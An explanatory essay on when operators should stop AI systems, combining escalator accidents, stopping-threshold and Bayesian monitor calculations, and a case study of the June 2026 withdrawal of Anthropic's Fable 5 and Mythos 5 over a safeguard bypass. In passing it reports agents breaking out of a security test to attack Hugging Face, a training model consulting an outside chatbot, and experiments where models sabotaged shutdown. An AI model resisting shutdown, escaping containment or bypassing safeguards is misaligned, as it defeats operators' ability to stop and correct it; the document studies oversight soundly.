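# Deciding to shut down an AI system under uncertainty and commercial pressure

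## What stopping an AI system means, and the two ways to be wrong

Companies that build AI systems sometimes have to decide whether to shut one down before they know whether it is dangerous. The decision falls to the operator, who runs the system and can stop it. The operator is usually the company that trains the system or offers it to customers. Stopping a harmless system loses whatever good it was doing, while leaving a dangerous one running may allow serious harm. In 2026 several developers faced this choice on incomplete or disputed evidence, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic.

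Deciding whether to press the emergency button on an escalator is a much simpler form of the same choice. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and that none pressed the marked button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A passer-by called for help after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. This kind of error is a miss, in which the operator, or here anyone within reach of the button, does not act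 in time on a real danger.

At the end of July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. By then the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to use the button. The person ahead of her pressed it, and the woman came away with a hand injury, as WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported.

Pressing the button also carries a risk. On May 6, 2026, a crowded escalator at a railway station in Thiruvananthapuram, in southern India, stopped with a jerk after someone pressed its emergency button. One passenger was injured in a fall and two had abrasions, according to ThePrint's *Escalator halt at Thiruvananthapuram railway station leaves few passengers injured* (2026). Preliminary findings in Elevator World's *India's Southern Railway Orders Probe After Sudden Escalator Reversal* suggest that someone pressed the button by accident and that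 the brake then slipped, so the steps ran backwards. If so, the press was a false alarm (a warning of danger when there was none), and the halt was a needless stop (a stop caused by a false alarm). *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems* (2021) reports that 2.5% of unplanned escalator stops can lead to falls.

Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. Perez notes that Washington's transit authority did not publicize the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. The escalator is an easy case because a bystander can see the trapped person, the machine halts in about two seconds, and a likely death is much worse than a possible fall. An AI operator often has none of these advantages.

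### What there is to stop

A model is the core of a modern AI system, a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and produces output, such as an answer or computer code. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A training run sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

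Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks may include writing and running software, so a model can do damage during training, before any customer has used it.

An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, because it has direct access to tools such as files, web browsers and outside services. Perez separates the model, which only produces requests, from the conventional program that carries them out. When an agent sends an email, for example, the model requests it and the program, which holds the account password, sends it. An operator can therefore stop an agent by interrupting the model, the program or the connection between them.

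Evidence of danger comes largely from evaluations and monitors. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under conditions the tester sets up. For example, it might test whether the model can break into a computer network. A monitor watches the system at work. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that at OpenAI the monitor is typically a second model that reviews everything the model in training does and raises an alert if it detects a problem.

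Who is affected by stopping a model depends on which stage it has reached. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which it becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

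### From ending a task to deleting a model

The smallest stop ends one task and leaves the model available for everything else. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that stops individual research jobs this way. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job receives an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running that model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system orders the job terminated, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the surrounding program may keep running, but without further output from the model. Undoing the stop usually means starting the job again, and the researcher or customer waiting for the result bears the loss.

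Those 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and it can take far longer to reach the point of giving that order. In September 2026, before Control Room, a model in training at OpenAI found a way to consult an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Diario TI reports. The run failed to stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should stop, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

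Pausing a training run is a larger step but still easy to reverse. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can halt within minutes and later resume from the last copy, losing only the work done since. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused certain training for two weeks after a security incident in the summer of 2026, and on August 28 it restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back for longer. The developer bears most of the immediate burden, because its chips sit idle or are reassigned and its release is delayed. Customers keep what they already have but may wait longer for an improvement.

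An operator can also leave the model running and cut its access to tools by revoking a password, closing an account or severing a network connection. This takes effect almost at once, and the operator can reverse it just as quickly, but it may leave other routes open. Perez warns that if one tool stops responding, an agent's program may try again, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. People who had given the agent a job are left with it half done, while those who only want the model to answer questions may notice no change.

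Withdrawing a model from users affects many more people. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from it and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, available only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. The weights were intact throughout, and the delay of nearly three weeks came from meeting the conditions for switching the models back on. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair security flaws, so a stop meant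 to reduce one danger may well have increased another.

The most drastic measures concern the weights themselves. An operator can shut down every running copy of a model and lock the weights in secure storage, which hurts the same users as a withdrawal but can be reversed. Deletion can be just as quick, but it is permanent. Replacing the model would require a new training run, at great expense, and the result would not be quite the same model. Deletion may also destroy the best evidence of whether the alarm was true. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the weights and operating records when the government orders a stop. Locked storage gives much of the protection of deletion against an accidental restart. Deletion adds most where the operator fears that someone will steal or misuse the stored copy. Neither measure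 affects copies that outsiders already hold.

No stop on this list undoes what an agent has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. An abrupt halt can even add to the damage. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction may cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent, so operators shut the process down in a fixed order. An agent that controls equipment or moves money may need similar care. For an operator in doubt, a small, reversible stop is often a good first step while staff investigate, provided that it contains the suspected danger.

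### Two neighbouring questions

Whether a system can be stopped and whether to stop it are different questions. The riders at Davis station had a working button and did not press it. Pressing the button can also fail to stop an escalator. If the escalator is heavily loaded and its brake is badly out of adjustment, the button disconnects the motor but nothing holds the steps, so they accelerate downwards under the passengers' weight. *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems* includes accounts from riders who pressed the switch repeatedly to no effect.

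A further worry is that an AI system may work around its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. The situations were artificial, and the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use. A model's resistance also has no effect until the surrounding program carries it out, and engineers can halt that program from outside. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants stop mechanisms in the hardware as well, because existing safety software is built on the assumption that someone can pull the plug. These are mainly engineering problems, but they affect the decision because an operator who expects a stop to become harder later has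 a reason to act sooner, on weaker evidence.

Slowing the whole field is also different from stopping one system. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. His counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the plan that same day. Both the employees' call and Amodei's plan concern how quickly future models should improve, and they depend on cooperation among rivals. An operator can stop its own system without such cooperation, and doing so is consistent with opposing a general slowdown. The difference was visible in August, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying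 some releases and OpenAI had paused some work, but neither company was stopping.

### The four possible outcomes

The outcome of a decision about a single system depends on whether the danger is real and whether the operator stops the system in time. The operator controls only the second. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was plainly a miss by OpenAI, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

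The withdrawal of Fable 5 is much harder to classify. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known and that no one had shown any harm. The absence of harm during the withdrawal cannot settle the dispute, because users had no access to the model. Since a needless stop can look exactly like a justified one, it can be harder to recognize afterwards than a miss, which often becomes obvious.

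| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the system in time | Justified stop: the operator prevents or limits the harm and bears the cost of the halt (Davis station, July 2026) | Needless stop: the halt has a cost and prevents nothing (Thiruvananthapuram, May 2026, on the preliminary findings) |
| The operator lets the system run, or stops it too late | Miss: the harm occurs, or nothing but luck prevents it (Davis station, February 2026) | Justified running: the system goes on being useful (an escalator on an ordinary day) |

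## How likely the danger must be before stopping is right

An operator that sees possible signs of danger can rarely find out at once whether the danger is real, but it can compare how bad it would be to stop needlessly with how bad it would be to miss a real danger. If a needless stop would do little damage and a miss would do a great deal, it may be right to stop even when the danger is probably not real. Doctors often reason this way. They may treat a patient for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when the disease is not very probable, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*.

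### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a needless stop, and M the extra loss from a miss, meaning the harm beyond what a timely stop would have cost. An operator that stops makes an error only if the system is safe, which has probability 1 − p. Its expected loss from error, the average over many decisions of the same kind, is (1 − p) × F. An operator that lets the system run makes an error only if the system is dangerous, so its expected loss is p × M. Stopping is the better choice when

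p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold, which depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless stop. The threshold is 50% if the two are equally bad and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the formula in 1975 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the stopping threshold. Both M and F should include losses to everyone affected, since an operator that counts only its own losses will get a different threshold.

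Suppose that in a hypothetical training run, a needless stop costs $0.5 billion and failing to stop a dangerous run costs $500 billion. Stopping then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of danger is above 0.5 / 500.5, or about 0.1%. At a probability of 0.2%, the expected loss is $1 billion from continuing and $0.499 billion from stopping, so the operator should stop even though the run is almost certainly safe.

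This calculation assumes that stopping averts the harm, but it may not if the model has already sent a copy of itself elsewhere or an attack is under way. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the medical version of the calculation to treatments that sometimes fail. If a stop causes a loss of F whether or not the danger is real, the full harm is F + M. If the stop prevents that harm with probability e, the threshold becomes F / (e × (F + M)). In the example, a stop that works half the time raises the threshold to 0.2%, and one that works a tenth of the time raises it to 1%. A stop that would make the harm worse is not justified at any probability.

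The probability and the loss must also refer to the same event. A "dangerous" run could be one where the model has a serious flaw, or one that will do serious harm unless someone stops it. If only half of flawed models go on to do harm, the operator can halve the probability or halve the loss, but doing both counts the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome they are trying to prevent. In the example, a dangerous run is one that will do the harm if nobody stops it.

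### Why an alarm that is probably false can justify a stop

An alarm makes danger more likely, but how likely depends on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are dangerous. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous. With no further evidence, the probability of danger is 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, so the operator should let the run continue.

Now add a monitor that flags 90% of dangerous runs and 1% of safe ones. A million runs would include 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor flags 90, and 999,900 safe ones, of which it flags 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

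P(danger given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%.

Stopping after an alarm is right even though more than 99% of alarms are false, because the 0.9% chance of danger is about nine times the threshold. After an alarm, the expected loss is about $4.5 billion if the run continues and $0.5 billion if it stops. An operator loses an average of $50 million per run if it ignores the monitor and $10 million if it stops at every alarm. Half of that $10 million comes from needless stops and half from dangerous runs that the monitor fails to flag. Stopping every run would cost about $500 million each time.

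People tend to overlook the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson also considers a computer network that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of which show traces of an intruder. Even if a detector caught all twenty and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

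Tests of a monitor can hide this problem because they usually include a far larger share of dangerous runs than ordinary use does. If half of all runs were dangerous, about 99% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be true. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from AI agent monitors were false on two benchmarks (standard sets of test cases). The same monitors would have a larger share of false alarms wherever unsafe behaviour is rarer than in those benchmarks.

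An operator may find it hard to keep acting on such alarms. In the example, there is a 40% chance that a hundred alarms in a row will all be false. Axelsson expected security staff to learn quickly to ignore a detector with such a record, even if they had time to investigate every alarm. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have not widely adopted the threshold formula either, because its results often look implausible next to ordinary practice.

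### When to investigate first

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a third choice, ordering a test before deciding, which is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result.

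For an AI operator, the main cost of investigating is often the harm that the system may do in the meantime. Waiting pays when this expected harm is smaller than the cost of the needless stops that the investigation avoids. If h is the probability that a dangerous run does its harm before the investigation ends, and c is the share of false alarms that the investigation clears, the operator should wait when

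p × h × M < (1 − p) × c × F.

In the example, an alarm has a 0.9% chance of indicating real danger. A half-hour investigation would clear 80% of false alarms and recognise every dangerous run, saving about $396 million on average by avoiding needless stops. If the model is working in a well-isolated environment, a dangerous run might have a 1% chance of doing its harm within the half hour. The expected harm from waiting is then about $45 million, and the operator should investigate first. If the model has reached the internet and is breaking into other computers, the chance might be 20%. The expected harm is then about $892 million, and the operator should stop at once. The two choices are equally good when a dangerous run has about a 9% chance of doing its harm within the half hour.

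Investigators can also clear a dangerous run by mistake. If they did so 5% of the time, the expected cost of waiting in the safer case would rise to about $265 million, but waiting would still be right. At 10%, the expected cost would be about $486 million, so the operator should stop immediately.

Pausing the system during the investigation is often better than either shutting it down or letting it run. If a half-hour pause costs $5 million, that is far less than the $45 million of expected harm from leaving even the well-isolated run going. Computer security has a similar problem, because responding to every signal of an intruder is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

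### Trading one error for the other

Many monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off at which a score triggers an alarm. Because the scores of safe and dangerous runs overlap, a looser cut-off catches more dangerous runs but also flags more safe ones. Signal detection theory represents this trade-off as a curve, which plots the share of dangerous runs caught against the share of safe runs flagged at every cut-off, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Reducing both missed dangerous runs and false alarms requires a monitor that separates safe runs from dangerous ones more clearly.

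With some further invented settings, the example works out as follows.

| Monitor | Dangerous runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Average loss per run from misses | Average loss per run from needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 70% | 0.2% | $15 million | $1 million | $16 million |
| Original cut-off | 90% | 1% | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Loose cut-off | 99% | 5% | $0.5 million | $25 million | $25.5 million |
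| Better monitor | 95% | 0.5% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

The loose cut-off nearly eliminates misses but more than doubles the total loss. With these costs and this base rate, evidence justifies a stop only if it is at least about ten times as likely in a dangerous run as in a safe one. An alarm at the original cut-off is 90 times as likely (90% against 1%). Moving to the loose cut-off catches another 9% of dangerous runs but flags another 4% of safe ones. The additional alarms are only about twice as likely in a dangerous run, so the operator would lose less by ignoring them.

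Real monitors show a similar trade-off. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half misbehaviour and half harmless. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. Many models were worse than some other model on both counts, so an operator using one of them could reduce both errors by switching. Changing the instructions helped less. Monitors asked to quote evidence for their verdicts missed fewer safety and permission violations, but their false alarms rose sharply.

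No cut-off score would have separated the true alarms from the false ones in the set that Yan and colleagues studied, because both kinds had similar scores throughout the range. The researchers instead trained a second system to pick out probable false alarms for people to review. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, this system found a third more of the false ones than the best existing method the researchers tried.

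A high detection rate is therefore not enough to make a monitor or a test useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A technique that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models cannot distinguish them from safe ones if it also succeeds against 90% of safe models. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the monitor flags a safe piece of work at any step, so longer tasks give the monitor more chances to raise one.

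### How much evidence to demand

Choosing a cut-off means deciding how bad each error would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists do this whenever they accept a hypothesis, because the evidence never proves it completely. People rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. So there is no single standard of proof for whether an AI system is dangerous. The same evidence might be too weak to support a published finding of danger but strong enough to justify a pause.

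Some institutions already accept more of one kind of error to avoid a worse one. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price applies the principle to AI and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

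Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for monkeys but not for children, and the hypothesis that it contains no live virus does not specify who will receive it. Jeffrey's division of labour fits the stopping threshold well, with evaluators estimating p and the people responsible for the decision estimating F and M.

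Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Douglas raises a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, using animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Researchers make judgements about how serious different errors would be before anyone calculates a probability, when they choose their methods, classify doubtful data and interpret the results. Similarly, someone evaluating an AI system must decide what counts as dangerous behaviour, and Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule gives a higher measured rate of harm for the same model. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid such judgements. Jeffrey's division is still useful if evaluators report these choices with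 the estimate, so that the operator can see how much caution it already includes.

### When the numbers are guesses

The most obvious objection to the threshold is that nobody knows the numbers. No developer has done enough large training runs to measure a base rate of one in 10,000. Testing a finished model does not solve this problem if the harm is rare. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, in which the model does nothing harmful. This result is 77% as likely if the model's true rate of harm is one in 1,000 as if it is one in 2,000, so it barely helps to distinguish the two rates. Informed people can also disagree enormously. Price recalls that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put it at about one in 100. At the example's threshold of 0.1%, those two estimates would lead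 to opposite decisions.

The best reply is that the operator only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. In the example, stopping after an alarm remains right unless the base rate is below about one in 90,000, or M is below about $56 billion. Either estimate alone could be nine times too high without changing the decision. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the operator at least knows which number to investigate.

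Jeffrey also discusses the minimax rule, which needs no probabilities. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the operator would stop every run, at an average cost of about $500 million, because the worst result of running is always a $500 billion loss. Jeffrey calls the rule extremely pessimistic. It also gives the operator no reason to use a monitor, since the operator would stop whether or not an alarm sounded. Using a rough probability therefore seems better than using the minimax rule.

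### Tiny chances of vast losses

As the possible loss M grows, the probability of disaster needed to justify stopping approaches zero. With a possible loss of $500 trillion, that threshold would be one in a million, and the base rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to stop every run, even if no alarm had gone off. A still larger loss could justify stopping for almost any disaster someone can imagine. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance that God exists makes faith worthwhile because the reward is so great.

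One approach is to ignore any probability below some minimum. This is risky for an operator that takes the same small chance many times. If 10,000 runs each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that commercial aircraft designers take much smaller probabilities seriously, aiming to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie does not propose a similar number for AI, because AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to calculate one.

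A better response is to apply the same standard to both sides of the comparison. Stopping every run might also do great harm, such as forgoing medical discoveries or leaving the field to a less careful developer, and F should include that harm. It also matters whether the evidence would look different if the system were safe. An alarm that is 90 times as likely in a dangerous run as in a safe one is a good reason to revise a probability, but a story about how disaster might happen is not if it would sound just as convincing about a harmless system. These replies deal with most speculative threats, but not all of them. A developer that still believed a run had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $500 trillion, with nothing comparable on the other side, should not begin it.

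### Harms that cannot be undone

The basic formula treats stopping and running as final choices. In practice, an operator can often restart a stopped system but may be unable to reverse the harm from a dangerous one. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice between developing a natural area, which cannot be undone, and preserving it, which leaves development possible later. If better information may arrive, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

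Option value can justify a pause when a permanent stop would be wrong. Suppose a weak warning sign puts the probability of danger at 0.05%, half the threshold in the example. Letting the run continue has an expected loss of $250 million, compared with about $500 million for cancelling it. If a $50 million pause would reliably show whether the danger is real, pausing is by far the best choice.

This argument for pausing assumes that the operator will learn something during the pause. If nobody investigates, or no available test could settle the question, a pause only postpones the decision and adds to the losses from delay. Stopping can also be irreversible. Deleting the weights removes the option of restarting the system, and a delay long enough for the research team to break up may do the same. An operator should therefore avoid permanent steps in either direction while useful evidence is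 still expected.

### The precautionary principle

The main alternative to weighing expected losses is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law and has several versions. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, traces it to the 1992 Rio Declaration, which said that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stopping threshold of a 0.9% chance of danger is compatible with this version, since it calls for stopping even when danger is far from certain.

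The later Wingspread Declaration went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to show that they keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose criticisms Ethics Unwrapped summarises, calls the precautionary principle vague because it does not specify how much precaution is enough, and incoherent because precautions have risks of their own. A rule against taking risks could forbid both running a medical AI system and withdrawing it from the patients who depend on it.

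Defenders of the principle can answer that it should apply only to catastrophic or irreversible harms, and that it is most useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Putting the burden of proof on the operator is also reasonable, because the operator knows its system best and has a financial interest in running it. But the operator still needs to know how much proof is enough, and the natural way to decide is to compare the harm from each of the two errors. In the example, the operator would have to show that the probability of danger is below 0.1%.

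Kaur calculates that even 100,000 test prompts without a harmful response could not halve the odds that a model has an elevated rate of harm, if that rate is below about one in 70,000. A developer that had to rule out a rarer danger through such tests alone could never release anything. *Affirmative safety* would therefore also accept evidence about a model's internal workings and training, and about the developer's security and readiness for an emergency.

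## What a needless stop costs

The threshold formula uses a single number, F, for the loss from a needless stop. F combines several losses that affect different people and last for different lengths of time. The more of these losses the operator can undo after a false alarm, the lower F is, and the less evidence the operator needs before stopping the system.

Revenue is the easiest loss to measure. An operator that withdrew a model earning $10 billion a year would lose about $520 million in 19 days, or less if some customers switched to its other models. A customer who postpones a project may still pay for it later, but most of the revenue from everyday use is gone. The operator also loses research time, because a paused training run can resume but the weeks of delay can't be recovered.

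Users may lose much more than they pay for the service. Someone writing a report with the model can finish it when access returns. A security team using it to find flaws in a hospital's software can also resume then, but if an attacker exploits one of those flaws during the outage, the harm may be permanent. The operator often does not know how many customers are doing work that cannot wait.

Some customers will move to a rival and stay there. For society as a whole this is mostly a transfer, because the rival gains the revenue that the operator loses, so an operator that counts all of that revenue in F will overstate the cost of stopping. The move does harm society if the rival is less careful, because people then depend on a more dangerous system. A false alarm may also make people slower to act on the next alarm, which could be real.

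### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had to accept most of these costs within a few hours. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had stronger classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set these classifiers to block many harmless requests about computer security too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

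Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of its release. They found a series of prompts that produced information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have withheld. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11, according to Nolan (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

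Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, without success. At 1 p.m. the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, citing a "national security threat". A source at Anthropic said the caller gave no details. The models were still online when the deadline passed. Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

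The order was an export control, which restricts who may receive a sensitive technology. It covered foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. The company left its other models running.

The letter cited national security without naming a specific concern. According to a Politico account relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials regarded Amazon's findings as "proof" of a security problem and described export controls as a last resort. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about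 Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic thought narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable for any developer, so treating one as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

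Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads Luta Security, agreed with much of this after Anthropic showed her the report. She said she was not being paid for her opinion. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that Fable 5 had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues, but had complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code", and that the researchers then took some further steps by hand. She considered this normal defensive work.

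Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. Every other model Anthropic tested, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to future models, faster warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for official tests.

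The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available worldwide on July 1. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reported.

Some of the harm outlasted the withdrawal. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Investors and customers also learned that access could end overnight. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their newest models. According to Willing's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions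 About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (2026), business customers had to consider how to keep operating through another shutdown.

### Why the withdrawal is hard to score

Outsiders cannot fully judge whether the alarm was false, because the government never said publicly exactly what danger it feared. If it feared that the bypass gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, the alarm was probably false, and Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence for that. The company had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

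None of this is evidence about whether a China-linked group had access to Mythos, and a classifier on Fable 5 would not have solved that problem. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the bypass, which suggests that the bypass was the main concern, but officials may have dealt with the possible access to Mythos privately.

A stop can also be right on the evidence available even if the alarm later proves false. Officials had a technical report and calls from at least six companies, and the model was exceptionally good at hacking. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concludes that there was no jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. A brief pause on Friday morning might have been far less damaging than what followed.

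The best argument against the stop is that it could not have prevented much. If weaker public models could do everything in the report, attackers could use those instead, so stopping needed a much stronger justification. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos. Mythos's greater capability is a reason to worry about what a more serious bypass might unlock, but Amazon's technique had not unlocked that capability.

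The same argument reduces the estimated harm from the withdrawal. Users could still do the tasks in the report with Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Defenders lost the ability to do work that only a Mythos-class model could do, which is also the work that would be most dangerous if misused.

Anthropic's shutdown went further than the government ordered. If the danger lay only in foreign access, withdrawing the models from Americans was needless, even if the order was justified. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have complied while keeping the service running for many of its users.

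### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

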